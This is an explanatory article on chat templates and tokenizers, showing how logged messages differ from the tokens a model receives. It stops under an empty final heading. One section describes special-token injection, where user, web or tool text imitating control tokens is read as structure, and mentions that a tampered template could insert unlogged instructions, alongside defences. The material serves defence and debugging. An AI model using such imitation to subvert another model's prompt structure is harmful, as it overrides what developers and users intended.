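# Chat templates and the gap between logged messages and the tokens a language model receives

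## How a list of messages becomes the tokens a model reads

Chat applications and agent frameworks store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a speaker label and some text. A language model takes in a single sequence of integers and predicts the next one. For most openly released models, a small program called a chat template converts the list of messages into text, and a tokenizer then splits that text into numbered pieces.

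The conversion matters to anyone who reads logs. Developers use them to find the cause of a bad answer, researchers score transcripts, and safety reviewers try to work out why an agent did what it did. They usually have the message list rather than the integers the model received, and the two can differ considerably. In the example below, two messages become 40 integers, 21 of which belong to a system message that neither the user nor the application wrote.

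### Tokens, control tokens and roles

A token is the unit a model takes in and puts out. It may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character, and each one has a number, its token ID. In *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen language models, the string " tokenization" splits into " token", which includes the leading space, and "ization". Qwen's developers built the vocabulary by byte pair encoding. They started from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merged the most frequent pair in a body of text until the vocabulary reached the size they wanted, 151,643 tokens. Because every byte is also a token, the vocabulary can represent any text. In English, a token averages roughly three or four characters.

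Qwen2.5, the version in the example below, has 22 further entries called control tokens, often also called special tokens, which represent structure rather than text. One marks the end of a document, two open and close a turn in a conversation, two enclose a tool call, and the other 17 are for images and code. A control token appears on screen as a short word between angle brackets, but the model receives a single integer, whose meaning it learned in training.

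A message has at least two fields, a role and its content. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the three traditional roles: "system" for instructions that set up the conversation, "user" for what the person writes, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Agents add a fourth, "tool", for the output of programs the model called. The message log is the list of these messages that an application or tracing tool stores.

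The prompt needs to mark each message's role because a chat model still works by continuing text. Hugging Face, the company that maintains the widely used Transformers library, makes this the central point of its guide *Chat templates*, explaining that language models "continue a sequence of tokens" whether or not they are chat-trained. A base model, which has had no chat training yet, may not answer even a simple question. In Lambert's example, it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since a list of questions is plausible text.

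Developers change this behaviour by training the model further on example conversations, all written in one fixed format. Each turn opens with a marker that names the role, followed by the text and an end-of-turn token. After enough examples, the model begins an answer after an assistant marker and produces the end-of-turn token when the answer is complete. The software that runs the model stops generating text at that token.

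A model learns its chat format during training, so a different format is unfamiliar input. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, lists the usual symptoms. With a wrong role marker, the model may echo another turn. With a wrong end-of-turn token, it may continue into a new speaker's turn, and without the assistant marker, it may continue the user's message. Stray whitespace tends to cause smaller but repeatable changes. A model can still answer an easy request quite well when the format is wrong, so a quick test can miss these mistakes.

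Leaving out the chat template can reduce the share of valid answers a model gives. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), a study of models that screen job applications, tested three small chat models with bare text prompts and then with their own templates. With the templates, the share of valid answers rose from 62% to 78% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 32% to 55% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 29% to 58% for Gemma-2-2B. The study mainly measured how often a verdict flips when only the presentation of a résumé changes, and the template had no consistent effect on that rate. It fell for both Llama models, from about 36% to 30% and 29%, and rose for Gemma from 36% to 46%.

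The template does not always help. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared prompts with and without it on 200 mathematics questions, with one worked example in each prompt, and the template lowered accuracy on all six models. The extra markers may have interfered because a worked example already shows the model what pattern to continue, but the comparison does not establish the cause. The paper was reproducing earlier work whose code applied the template for three models and omitted it for a fourth. An evaluation report that names only the model and the questions therefore leaves out a choice that can raise or lower the score.

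### The formula and the three levels of record

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, write the conversion as a single equation: the prompt tokens are the tokenizer applied to the template applied to the messages. Templates commonly take two more inputs, and with those the formula is

`prompt tokens = Tokenize(Template(messages, tools, options))`

Here "tools" means the tool schemas, structured descriptions of the programs the model may call, and "options" means whatever settings the template accepts.

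Lambert prints a typical template with comments, written in Jinja, a language for filling text into patterns. It runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the first message is a system message.
2. It outputs a token that marks the beginning of the sequence.
3. It goes through the messages in order and stops with an error if user and assistant do not alternate.
4. For each message it outputs the start-of-turn token, the name of the role, a newline, the content with spaces trimmed from both ends, the end-of-turn token and another newline.
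5. If the caller has set the option for it, it ends with the opening of an assistant turn and no content.

That last piece is the generation prompt, and the model answers by continuing from it. Even this teaching example changes its input a little. Because of the trimming, a message produces the same prompt with or without a trailing space, so you can't tell from the prompt which version was in the log.

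The tokenizer then gives each control token in the string its single ID and splits the text in between by byte pair encoding. Depending on its settings, it may also add a beginning-of-sequence token. Hugging Face warns that a developer who renders the text first and tokenizes it afterwards can end up with two.

One model call can leave three records. The message log holds roles and contents as the application stores them. The rendered prompt is the string the template produces, including any text the template adds. The token IDs are the input the model receives. He et al. use separate symbols for the message-level context and the token-level prompt, because the program that runs an agent usually handles messages, while training requires the exact tokens.

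Rendering the logged messages as a prompt requires the right template, tools and options. Converting that prompt to token IDs requires the right tokenizer and settings. Decoding the IDs back to text can lose information, because different sequences of IDs can produce the same string.

### Two messages, forty tokens

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), an article about training agents, contains a conversion small enough to check by hand. The code loads the tokenizer of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and gives it two messages. The user's message is "What's 2+2?" and the assistant's is "4." There are no tools and no system message. The code prints 40 integers, which decode like this:

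| Positions | Token IDs | Decoded | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 151644, 8948, 198 | start-of-turn token, "system", newline | template |
| 4–13 | 2610, 525, 1207, 16948, 11, 3465, 553, 54364, 14817, 13 | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." | template |
| 14–19 | 1446, 525, 264, 10950, 17847, 13 | " You are a helpful assistant." | template |
| 20–21 | 151645, 198 | end-of-turn token, newline | template |
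| 22–24 | 151644, 872, 198 | start-of-turn token, "user", newline | template, with the role from the log |
| 25–31 | 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30 | "What's 2+2?" | log |
| 32–33 | 151645, 198 | end-of-turn token, newline | template |
| 34–36 | 151644, 77091, 198 | start-of-turn token, "assistant", newline | template, with the role from the log |
| 37–38 | 19, 13 | "4." | log |
| 39–40 | 151645, 198 | end-of-turn token, newline | template |

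Published material is enough to check most of this. Elsewhere in the article, Hugging Face decodes sequences that contain both turn tokens, the two role names, the newline and the digit 4. Qwen's documentation gives the wording of the system message, which is the default for conversations without one, and it fits the sixteen integers in positions 4 to 19. The ID 525 appears at both occurrences of "are", and 13 appears at both full stops and again after the 4. "You" also occurs twice but has two IDs, 2610 and 1446, because the second "You" has a space before it.

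The system turn takes up 21 of the 40 tokens. The text in the log, a seven-token question and a two-token answer, accounts for nine. The remaining ten mark the user and assistant turns: two start-of-turn tokens, two end-of-turn tokens, two role names and four newlines.

The 21 added tokens make up a large share of this prompt because the conversation is so short. They would barely lengthen a transcript of ten thousand tokens, but they would still be an instruction at the front of the prompt. Someone who searched the logged messages to learn why the model said Alibaba created it would find no explanation.

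The template is responsible. With the same tokenizer and the same two messages, a bare template that only wraps each message in its turn markers produces 19 tokens instead of 40. Qwen's developers have since made a similar change, dropping the default system message from Qwen3 onward, according to the later edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts*.

The 40 tokens represent the finished conversation. Before the model answered, the log would have held only the user's question, and the template, with the generation prompt switched on, would have produced only the first 36 tokens. A model that answers "4." then generates three tokens: the digit, the full stop and the end-of-turn token. Hugging Face shows these three IDs as a sample output. The template adds the fortieth token, the newline after the answer, when it renders the completed turn.

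### How templates came to travel with the model

Early GPT models took plain text. In March 2023 OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to outside developers through an interface that accepts messages. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* says that the model still receives a sequence of tokens, in a format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML). Microsoft's documentation for the model says that OpenAI trained it on special tokens that delimit the parts of the prompt.

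OpenAI also published a short description of ChatML, and *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023) preserves a copy. A ChatML document is a sequence of messages, each with a header that names the speaker and a body of text. In the description, control tokens appear as list items separate from the surrounding text. It also includes a single-string version, marked unsafe because a user could type something that looks like a control token.

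Other developers use other formats. Llama 2, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, puts one pair of tags around each user message and a different pair around the system message. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses user messages in instruction tags, while Zephyr-7B labels each speaker. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) used five chat models, each with a different format: Qwen2.5 uses ChatML, Llama 3.1 uses role headers, Phi-3 uses a simple tag for each role, Mistral uses its bracketed instruction tags, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses only the plain-text labels "User:" and "Assistant:".

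Experiments on roles are harder to run because each model family marks a role such as "user" or "tool" with different tokens. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which tests whether models flag an error more readily when the same text appears under a different role, therefore records the exact opening and closing tags for every model tested.

Before October 2023, a developer who wanted to run a chat model had to find its format in the documentation, which didn't always include it, and write the formatting code by hand. The Transformers library had some formatting code, but only one version per model class, so every model built on the Llama architecture got the same format, even if it had been trained with a different one. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) calls using the wrong format a "silent error". The program raises no exception, but the model performs worse and the cause is very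 hard to find.

To address this, Hugging Face stored the template with the tokenizer, as Jinja code that users download along with the model. Its engineers had considered using a fixed prefix and suffix for each role, which would have been simpler, but rejected the idea because several models would have needed awkward workarounds. A common standard would have been simpler still, but Hugging Face thought it was too late because important models had already been trained on incompatible formats. It recommended ChatML for new models. A model without a template used the default for its class, a fallback that the same article describes as fragile and another source of silent bugs.

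Because a template is a program rather than a table of tags, developers can put checks and logic into it, which the article describes as an advantage. A template can insert a sentence, drop a field, treat the last message differently from the others or reject the whole conversation, and none of this appears in the log.

When the template, tokenizer, tools and options are fixed, the messages determine the tokens, and anyone with a laptop can repeat the Qwen2.5 conversion. But a message log may contain only the messages, and when the model is accessed through a company's interface, the log's reader may have no way to obtain the rest.

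## What a chat template adds to the messages

A template's output can depend not only on the messages but also on the date, the settings the caller passes, which copy of the template is used and the software that runs it. Two calls with identical logs can therefore send the model different prompts.

### A short template, line by line

The template for Llama 3, one of Meta's open model families, is short enough to read in full. It appears in Debian's *test-chat-template.cpp*, a copy of a test file from llama.cpp, which is a widely used C++ program for running models on ordinary computers. Without the Jinja punctuation, and with names in capitals standing for the control tokens, it comes to this:

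```
1  for each message:
2      text = START_HEADER + role + END_HEADER + two newlines
3             + trim(content) + END_OF_TURN
4      if this is the first message: text = BEGIN_SEQUENCE + text
5      output text
6  output START_HEADER + "assistant" + END_HEADER + two newlines
```

The test conversation has a system message ("You are a helpful assistant"), three user messages and two replies. The second reply is "I am an assistant" with three spaces on each side.

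The loop resembles the one in Lambert's template, but it doesn't check that user and assistant messages alternate. Line 2 also copies the role's name from the log unchecked. Any string can be a role, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*, so a message with the role "reviewer" would get a header containing that word, even if no such header appeared in the model's training data. Other templates are stricter. The one for Google's Gemma 7B stops with an error if the first message is a system message, and it writes "model" where the log has "assistant".

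On line 3 the template trims the content, which removes the six spaces. The template for OpenHermes 2.5, a model that uses the ChatML format, does no trimming, so its prompt for the same conversation keeps all six. A template laid out for readability may also add stray whitespace to the prompt, because Jinja by default prints the line breaks and indentation around a command. Hugging Face recommends starting each command with a hyphen, which strips the whitespace before it.

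Line 6 writes the generation prompt even if the caller hasn't asked for it, so a finished conversation rendered with this template still ends with the opening of another assistant turn.

A caller can also leave the last turn open. Hugging Face's `continue_final_message` option removes the tokens that would end the final message, so the model continues it. In Hugging Face's example, the application writes the first few characters of a JSON object as the assistant, and the model completes the object. Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline turns this option on automatically when the last message has the assistant role. If the application then stores the whole reply as one assistant message, the application's words appear in the log as the model's.

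### Default system messages

The 21 unlogged tokens in the Qwen2.5 example came from a default system message, which the template adds when the log has none. Developers decide whether a model has such a default. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses two models that fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The template for one of them, Dream, adds the system message "You are a helpful assistant.", while the template for the other, LLaDA, adds none. This does little harm in the paper's experiments because they mostly compare each model with a modified version of itself. But anyone ranking Dream against LLaDA on the same questions would be comparing them under different prompts.

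A default system message can also restrict what a model answers. If there is no system message anywhere in the message list, the template for deepseek-coder-33b-instruct, a programming model, adds one. It states that "you only answer questions related to computer science" and that the model will refuse politically sensitive questions, questions about security and privacy, and anything else outside computer science. If a log shows the model declining a question about an election, a reader might attribute the refusal to training, even though the prompt contained an explicit instruction to refuse. The template leaves out this default when the application supplies any system message, even "You are a helpful assistant", so a developer who adds that line as boilerplate can remove the restriction without knowing it existed.

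To find out which default message applies, you have to run the template or at least follow its conditions. In the same test file, the template for Cohere's Command R+ model contains a default message describing the model as "brilliant" and "sophisticated", but the template adds it only if `false == true`, so it never reaches the prompt.

In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the template fills the system turn with its own text. The newsletter Asimov's Addendum reports that this turn holds the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the current date and a reasoning level, and that the message the developer labelled "system" goes into a separate turn with the role "developer". The developer's message therefore has a different role in the prompt than in the log.

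### Dates

Llama 3.1's template writes a system turn in every prompt, even when the log has no system message, and puts two dates in it. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita et al., 2024) prints the two lines as "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024". In a copy of the template on Hugging Face, the second date is a fixed default that a caller can replace with the `date_string` option. If an application doesn't set this option, the model receives a July 2024 date no matter when the application runs.

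If the log has a system message, the template puts the dates ahead of it in the same turn. The example in Meta's *Llama 3.1* has the cutoff date, today's date, a blank line and then "You are a helpful assistant". Nothing in the prompt marks where the template's text stops and the developer's begins. Meta's example also spells out the month in "23 July 2024", whereas the template abbreviates it.

Later templates read the clock. The Llama 3.2 template, also on Hugging Face, uses `date_string` if the caller sets it. Otherwise it calls a function that returns today's date, and if the software running the template doesn't offer that function, it falls back to 26 July 2024. Take a log with one message, in which a user asks "Is it the weekend?", and no `date_string`:

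| How the template runs | Date line in the prompt | Right answer for that date |
|---|---|---|
| On Friday 4 December 2026, with a clock | "Today Date: 04 Dec 2026" | No |
| On Saturday 5 December 2026, with a clock | "Today Date: 05 Dec 2026" | Yes |
| On either day, without a clock | "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024" | No (it was a Friday) |

The messages are the same in all three rows, but the prompts differ. A reader who saw "no" in Friday's log and "yes" in Saturday's might call the model inconsistent, even though it answered two different prompts correctly. On Saturday without a clock, the model's "no" is correct given its prompt, but it is the wrong answer for the user.

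When a template inserts the current date, the choice of clock can change the prompt. docs.rs' *Crate hf_chat_template* documents a Rust program for rendering these templates that can use local time (as Hugging Face's Python library does), universal time, or a fixed time for repeatable tests. At 11:30 p.m. on 4 December in New York, local time gives the 4th and universal time gives the 5th. A fixed time is also useful for reconstructing an old prompt, because rendering last month's log with either of the other clocks would insert today's date.

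### Switching reasoning up, down and off

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and templates often control how much reasoning they write, sometimes by adding a sentence to the prompt. Frédéric Guigand's *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8* (2026), a replacement for the official Qwen templates, quotes the text for Qwen 3.8's effort settings. The lowest setting adds text that begins "Reasoning effort is set to low. Keep your thinking brief and focused". The medium setting in Guigand's template adds nothing, and the highest, "xhigh", adds an instruction to think carefully, check the main assumptions and consider alternatives.

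According to Guigand, the official template defaults to xhigh, which often exhausts the token budget before the model gets to an answer. Guigand's template defaults to medium. If a request doesn't specify a setting, the official template adds an instruction to think hard and Guigand's does not, even when the model and messages are the same. Anyone comparing two hosts of Qwen 3.8 on speed or length of reasoning would need to know which template each host runs.

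A second method relies on the model continuing whatever text it receives. Qwen3 puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows that when the caller sets `enable_thinking` to false, the template starts the assistant's turn with both tags, separated only by blank lines. Because the reasoning section is already closed, the model normally writes the answer next. The template for QwQ, an earlier Qwen model, writes only the opening tag, which forces the model to reason in every reply.

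When `enable_thinking` is true, the template inserts nothing, and the model can either reason first or answer directly. A Qwen3 log with an answer and no reasoning therefore has at least two possible explanations. The template may have closed the reasoning block in advance, or the model may have answered directly when it could have reasoned. The messages look the same in both cases, but only the second is evidence about when models reason on their own.

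### Options, versions and copies

Chat templates have no fixed set of options. Hugging Face lets the caller pass any named value to a template, which can use it in its conditions. A value that the template never mentions has no effect, so a record that `enable_thinking` was false does not prove that the model's reasoning was off. For instance, the lines of QwQ's template that Hugging Face prints don't check that option. Qwen 3.8's official template does check it, and according to Guigand it stops with an error if the value is false. Adding a tool to the request can also change the format of the whole conversation, because some models come with several templates, and Hugging Face's library picks the one named `tool_use`, if there is one, when the caller supplies tools.

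Templates can also change while the model stays the same. In *Update chat_template.jinja*, the user baseten-admin proposed a one-line edit that would make a template insert January 2024 as the knowledge cutoff. The edit would not change the model's weights or its name in a log.

Guigand's template counts failed tool calls. After the first failure it inserts a diagnostic warning into the prompt, and after a second in a row it inserts an urgent one that pushes the model towards a fundamentally different approach. A log without these warnings shows two errors followed by a change of plan, so a reader could easily conclude that the model noticed on its own that it was stuck. Earlier versions inserted no warning when the tool's output was 600 characters or longer, as ordinary error reports often are. Version 22.3, released on 20 August 2026, a day after version 22.2, removed that limit for output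 with clear signs of failure. The same failed run can therefore produce a prompt with or without a warning, depending on which version the host had installed.

That template also removes text. A user can type a short tag in a message to turn reasoning off for that turn. The template detects the tag and deletes it, so the tag stays in the log but never reaches the model.

The template in use may differ from the one on the model's public page, even if the page gives an exact version number. People who run models locally often convert them to GGUF, a format that stores the weights, tokenizer and template in one file. Later corrections to the template on the model's page don't change the copy in that file. Guigand supplies a script that reports which template version a model folder or GGUF file contains. The script can't identify the template in use if someone has overridden the file's template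 when starting llama.cpp or in the settings of the desktop program LM Studio.

Overriding the template can noticeably change a model's behaviour. The guide to running Google's Gemma 4 on vLLM, an inference server (software that receives requests, builds the prompt and runs the model), recommends starting the server with a separate template file. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?* (2026), a user of vLLM 0.20.0 reports that the model's reasoning was missing during tool calls with that file and returned without it. This is one person's report, but the two setups differ only in the command that started the server, which no conversation log would include.

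Anyone able to tamper with a template could also use it to insert instructions that never appear in the message log.

### The same template in different engines

Jinja began as a Python library, and Hugging Face's Transformers runs templates with the Python version, Jinja2. But much of the software that runs models isn't written in Python. *Why Jinja2 in C++?* (2026) lists three options for running a model on a phone or in a web browser: include a Python interpreter, which is heavy and slow to start; write each model's format by hand; or build a new Jinja engine. Several groups have built engines, including Hugging Face's *@huggingface/jinja* in JavaScript, MiniJinja (documented on docs.rs) in Rust, and llama.cpp's engine in C++, which started from the JavaScript one.

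llama.cpp also has an older formatter that doesn't run templates. It searches the template's text for telltale strings, guesses which known format the model uses and applies a handwritten version of it. A comment in the source code, in a copy on Hugging Face, warns that the function "is not a jinja parser". llama.cpp's test file therefore lists two correct outputs for some models, one for each route.

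Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, is the clearest case. Its template has one branch for user messages and one for assistant messages, and none for system messages. The test conversation begins with the system message "You are a helpful assistant" and the user message "Hello":

| Software | Start of the prompt |
|---|---|
| llama.cpp's older formatter | A system turn with "You are a helpful assistant", then a user turn with "Hello" |
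| llama.cpp's Jinja engine | One user turn with "You are a helpful assistant", a newline and "Hello" |
| Jinja2 in Python, running the template as written | A user turn with "Hello" |

The first two rows are the expected outputs in Debian's copy of the test file, and the third follows from the template's code. The system message keeps its role in the first prompt, becomes part of the user message in the second and is missing from the third. The second result comes from llama.cpp's workarounds, which change the input before the template runs, rather than from how the engine interprets Jinja. Here, llama.cpp moved the system message to where the template would include it. Most developers would probably want this, but it means the template and the messages alone don't determine the prompt.

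The results for Gemma 7B vary in a similar way. In Python, the template rejects the conversation because it has a system message. Both llama.cpp routes accept the conversation and put the system message in the user's turn, but one adds a blank line after it and the other adds a single newline.

Other differences come from the template engines. Templates often use a Jinja filter called `tojson` to write tool definitions as JSON. Python puts a space after each comma and colon, but a common Rust library does not. According to a test on docs.rs for mlxrs, a Rust package for running models, its filter had been leaving out these spaces, so the model received `{"name":"café"}` where the Python version would have given it `{"name": "café"}`. The two are equivalent as JSON but are different strings, so they may be split into different tokens. Hugging Face also warns that when a template prints a list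 or dictionary directly, some engines put single quotation marks around the strings and others use double quotation marks.

A template may also use a feature that an engine lacks. If llama.cpp can't parse a model's template, it uses ChatML instead, a behaviour that ochafik introduced in *tool-call*. The program keeps running, but the model may never have been trained on that format. Engines add missing features over time, so the tokens a model receives can also depend on the engine's version. In April 2026, for example, llama.cpp's *jinja : support ensure_ascii=true, string repetition and int/float self-filtering* added three features that the template for the model Reka Edge needed.

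Differences this small can change what the model writes. A developer comparing llama.cpp with Hugging Face's library found that llama.cpp's prompt had more tokens, and traced the extra ones to a newline after each image or other media item. The code joined all parts of a message with newlines and treated the media marker as text. The fix, which SemanticDiff reproduces, removed the newline. Both programs then had the same number of input tokens, and the model's output was identical.

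## Control tokens and text that looks like them

Comparing rendered prompts reveals differences between template engines, but identical rendered prompts can still become different token IDs. This can happen when a message contains the name of a control token as ordinary text, as messages sometimes do when people study or debug language models.

### One line of code, two token sequences

The model receives a control token as a single ID, but people refer to it by a name made of ordinary characters. For the end-of-document token in the Qwen models, the name is "endoftext" with a vertical bar and an angle bracket on each side. According to Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on the tokenizer of the early model Qwen-7B, these names exist only for ease of reference. In theory, the tokens never occur in input text, and software adds them after processing the text.

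Byte pair encoding can't produce a control token. In Qwen-7B, merging bytes always produces an ordinary token, with an ID from 0 to 151642. The end-of-document token has the next ID, 151643, which the tokenizer has to assign in a separate step. The tokenizer's settings determine whether it takes that step when the token's name appears in a text.

The note's example is a line of Python that prints the name of the end-of-document token. It can become either of these sequences:

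| How the tokenizer treats the name | Token IDs | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| As ordinary text | 1350, 9639, 91, 8691, 723, 427, 91, 82598 | `print`, `("<`, vertical bar, `endo`, `ft`, `ext`, vertical bar, `>")` |
| As a control token | 1350, 445, 151643, 899 | `print`, `("`, end-of-document token, `")` |

The first sequence is correct because the model receives the characters the programmer typed. In the second, the model receives a signal in the middle of a line of code that one document has ended and another is about to begin. The neighbouring tokens also change, because they no longer include the angle brackets.

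Both sequences decode to the same line, so you can't tell from the message log or the rendered prompt which one the model received. If a user asks what this line prints and the model answers that it prints an empty string, the log makes this look like careless reading. But if the model received the second sequence, it never received the characters it was asked about.

The characters that spell a control token can be encoded either as ordinary text or as the control token itself, which marks structure. Ordinary words can also be split into tokens in more than one way, but the result is always text.

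### How the two get mixed up

The tokenizer can mistake message text for control tokens because it runs after the template. A Jinja template writes its control tokens by name, as plain characters in the same string as the messages. The tokenizer then searches that string for the names, without any record of which characters came from the template and which came from a message.

Suppose a student asks a ChatML model "What does X do?", where X is the text of the end-of-turn token. The rendered user turn contains that text twice, once from the student and once from the template. If the tokenizer recognises both copies as control tokens, the turn ends after "What does", and " do?" is left outside any turn. If it recognises neither, the student's question survives intact, but the template's own markers also become ordinary text and the prompt no longer has any turns. The tokenizer should recognise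 only the template's copy, but a plain string doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart, a limitation described in the documentation for llama.cpp's Jinja engine.

The security consequence is that content from a user, a web page or a tool can be taken for structure.

The ambiguity can arise only where a message contains the name of a control token in that model's vocabulary, so someone reading logs can find those messages with a text search. To determine what the model received, they then need to know either the token IDs or the exact tokenizer, its settings and how the software called it.

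### Settings that decide what the tokenizer searches

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the `split_special_tokens` setting controls whether the tokenizer splits control-token names into ordinary tokens. It is off by default, so the tokenizer keeps the names whole and gives them their reserved IDs (Hugging Face, *Transformers documentation*). Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, tried both values on the name of the assistant marker in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The tokenizer returned the single ID 32001 with the setting off and six ordinary IDs (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958) with it on.

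The setting applies to the whole string the developer passes in. Turning it on for a finished prompt would break up the template's own markers along with any imitations, so it is useful mainly for encoding message text separately. Willison expected the library's function for applying chat templates to solve the problem, but wanted confirmation. A function that renders a Jinja template to a plain string and then tokenizes it has the same problem as doing the two steps by hand.

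Qwen-7B's tokenizer originally treated control-token names in text as ordinary characters, and developers had to add the real tokens afterwards. The Qwen team calls this the correct behaviour, but it conflicted with common, "albeit unsafe", practice and made extra work for developers. By default, the tokenizer now converts every known control-token name into the real token. The line of Python above was therefore eight tokens under the old default and is four under the new one, although the model and the message are the same.

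A caller can restore the old behaviour by passing an empty set as `allowed_special`, or list particular names to recognise. If the list includes the end-of-document token, the tokenizer recognises that name no matter who wrote it. Another setting, `disallowed_special`, makes the tokenizer stop with an error when it finds a name listed there.

Some applications reject text that contains the name of a control token. In *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop describes working on a code repository that teaches how language models work. A coding assistant rejected its files because they contained the name of the start-of-turn token. A forum reply said this was a deliberate guardrail. Rejecting the text leaves no doubt about what the model received, but it also stops people from asking about legitimate files.

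llama.cpp tries to keep the missing information. Its Jinja engine can label text from the messages as input and carry that label through the template. The output is then a list of pieces, each flagged as input or not, and the server can look for control tokens only in the pieces that came from the template. A developer has to switch the labelling on.

The llama.cpp documentation gives two caveats about labelling. Some templates build a turn's marker from the role name in the message. Labelling treats the role name as input, so the assembled marker no longer works as a control token. Other templates put a space before the message so that the tokenizer can merge it with the first word. Labelling assigns the space to the template and the word to the input, so they become separate tokens. Labelling can therefore change the token IDs of a conversation that contains no imitation markers.

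A template can also check messages itself. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, a community replacement for the gpt-oss template, checks messages in every role by default, and a caller can disable the checks with the `allow_injection` option. This is another setting that affects how the software handles a message but doesn't appear in an ordinary log.

### Kimi K3 builds the token IDs directly

The more thorough solution is to never create the single string. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, comes without a Jinja template. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* explains that a Python program builds the sequence of token IDs directly. The program adds a reserved ID wherever it needs a structural marker, and it encodes text from a user or a tool as ordinary content, whatever characters that text contains.

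K3's chat format builds most of its structure from three control tokens: an opening token (ID 163587), a closing token (163588) and a separator (163589). A fourth control token (163586) marks the end of a message. A section of reasoning begins with the opening token, the ordinary word "think" and the separator. A user can type the written form of these control tokens, but the chat path doesn't turn that text into the tokens themselves.

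vLLM's source code shows how the server handles a request. It takes images and other media out of the messages and, where it can match them, puts tool results in the order of the calls they answer. It then passes the conversation to K3's program with the instruction to return token IDs instead of text, and sends those IDs on to the model. A comment in the vLLM code explains why the server can't render the text first and tokenize it later: the markers and the user's text need different encodings, and the rendered string no longer separates them. vLLM has implemented this both in Python and in Rust.

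vLLM serves a model called Inkling the same way as K3. Its code for Inkling requires the tokenizer to provide two functions. One takes text and returns a list of IDs, and the other takes the name of a control token and returns a single ID. The program that builds the prompt has to call one or the other for each piece it adds, so whether a piece becomes a control token no longer depends on what the text looks like.

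The protection covers only software that uses the chat path. According to a user's bug report on Moonshot AI's page for K3, user text sent through that path cannot produce any of the 256 control tokens. But the tokenizer's general `encode` function recognises all 256 by default, so if a developer encodes a user's message directly, any text in it that matches a control token becomes that token.

The same report contains an odd case in which two functions of one tokenizer disagree. The user gave both of them the end-of-turn name from the previous generation, Kimi K2:

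| Call | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| `tok.encode(...)` | 27, 91, 348, 11129, 91, 29 |
| `tok(...)` | 163840 |

K3 doesn't use this token. Its tokenizer files still register seven names from K2, apparently by oversight, and only the second function checks that list. The resulting ID is invalid because K3's vocabulary has 163,840 entries, numbered 0 to 163839. In the user's test with a stand-in table of the same size, looking up the ID caused an error. A record of how a string became tokens therefore needs to include which function the software called, even if it used the official K3 tokenizer.

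Direct construction is awkward for programs such as llama.cpp that expect a Jinja template, so a contributor to Moonshot AI's page wrote one for K3. The contributor compared its output with the official program's on 24,000 randomly generated conversations, some containing imitation markers, and the text matched byte for byte every time. The one known limitation concerned tool arguments that arrive as a JSON string.

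That is good evidence that the template writes the right text, but it doesn't establish that the model will receive the right tokens. A server that tokenizes the text afterwards can still turn text that looks like a control token into a real one. prince-canuma's *Kimi K3 tokenizer*, a community version that includes a Jinja template, warns of this and recommends encoding untrusted text in separate segments.

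Even with direct construction, some messages in the log may not reach the model. The contributor noticed that K3's program silently skips any message whose role isn't user, system, tool or assistant. An application that labels its instructions "developer", the role OpenAI now prefers in its interface, could therefore lose them unless other software changes the role first.

### Finding structure in the model's output

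The same ambiguity arises when the model answers. An output parser has to divide the generated tokens into reasoning, reply and tool calls before the application can store them as a message. It can decode everything to text and search for markers, or look for the reserved IDs before decoding.

Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), which introduces a library for converting between messages and tokens, takes the second approach. On Qwen3, the tag that opens a tool call has its own ID. The parser scans for that ID and decodes only the stretches between control tokens. If a user asks how tool calls work and the model spells out the tag in ordinary tokens, the parser leaves it in the reply. A text search would find the same characters and could report a tool call that the model never made. Parsing by ID still fails if the model generates the real control token while trying to quote the tag, because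 the parser will treat it as structure.

vLLM has a component that combines the two methods. It compares each new token ID with a table of known control tokens, and only what remains goes on to a text search. vLLM's text search has to be cautious because output arrives in fragments. When a fragment could be the beginning of a tool-call tag, the program holds it back until the next one completes the tag or rules it out.

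For K3, vLLM's documentation also describes a tool-call parser that works on decoded text. Decoding usually drops control tokens or puts spaces between them, so the parser must turn off both behaviours to find its markers. It then reads each text argument up to the first closing marker. If the argument itself contains the characters of that marker, the parser can't distinguish them from the real end, which vLLM lists as a known limitation. If K3 wrote a file documenting its own format, the parser could cut the file off at the first example of a closing marker, and the log would record the shortened version as the model's tool call.

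## How tool definitions, calls and results are written into the prompt

An application usually sends each tool's schema in a separate field of the request, so the message list doesn't include it. In OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the application sends the tool definitions again after a tool call, along with the original prompt, the call and its output.

A language model has no separate input for tools, so software has to write the tool definitions into the same token sequence as the conversation. For OpenAI's hosted models, the definitions go into the system message and count as input tokens, according to *Function calling*, a copy of an OpenAI guide. Anthropic's interface also builds a tool prompt from the definitions. For an agent with many tools, the definitions can take up much of the prompt, but a log that holds only messages doesn't include them.

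### One tool in two formats

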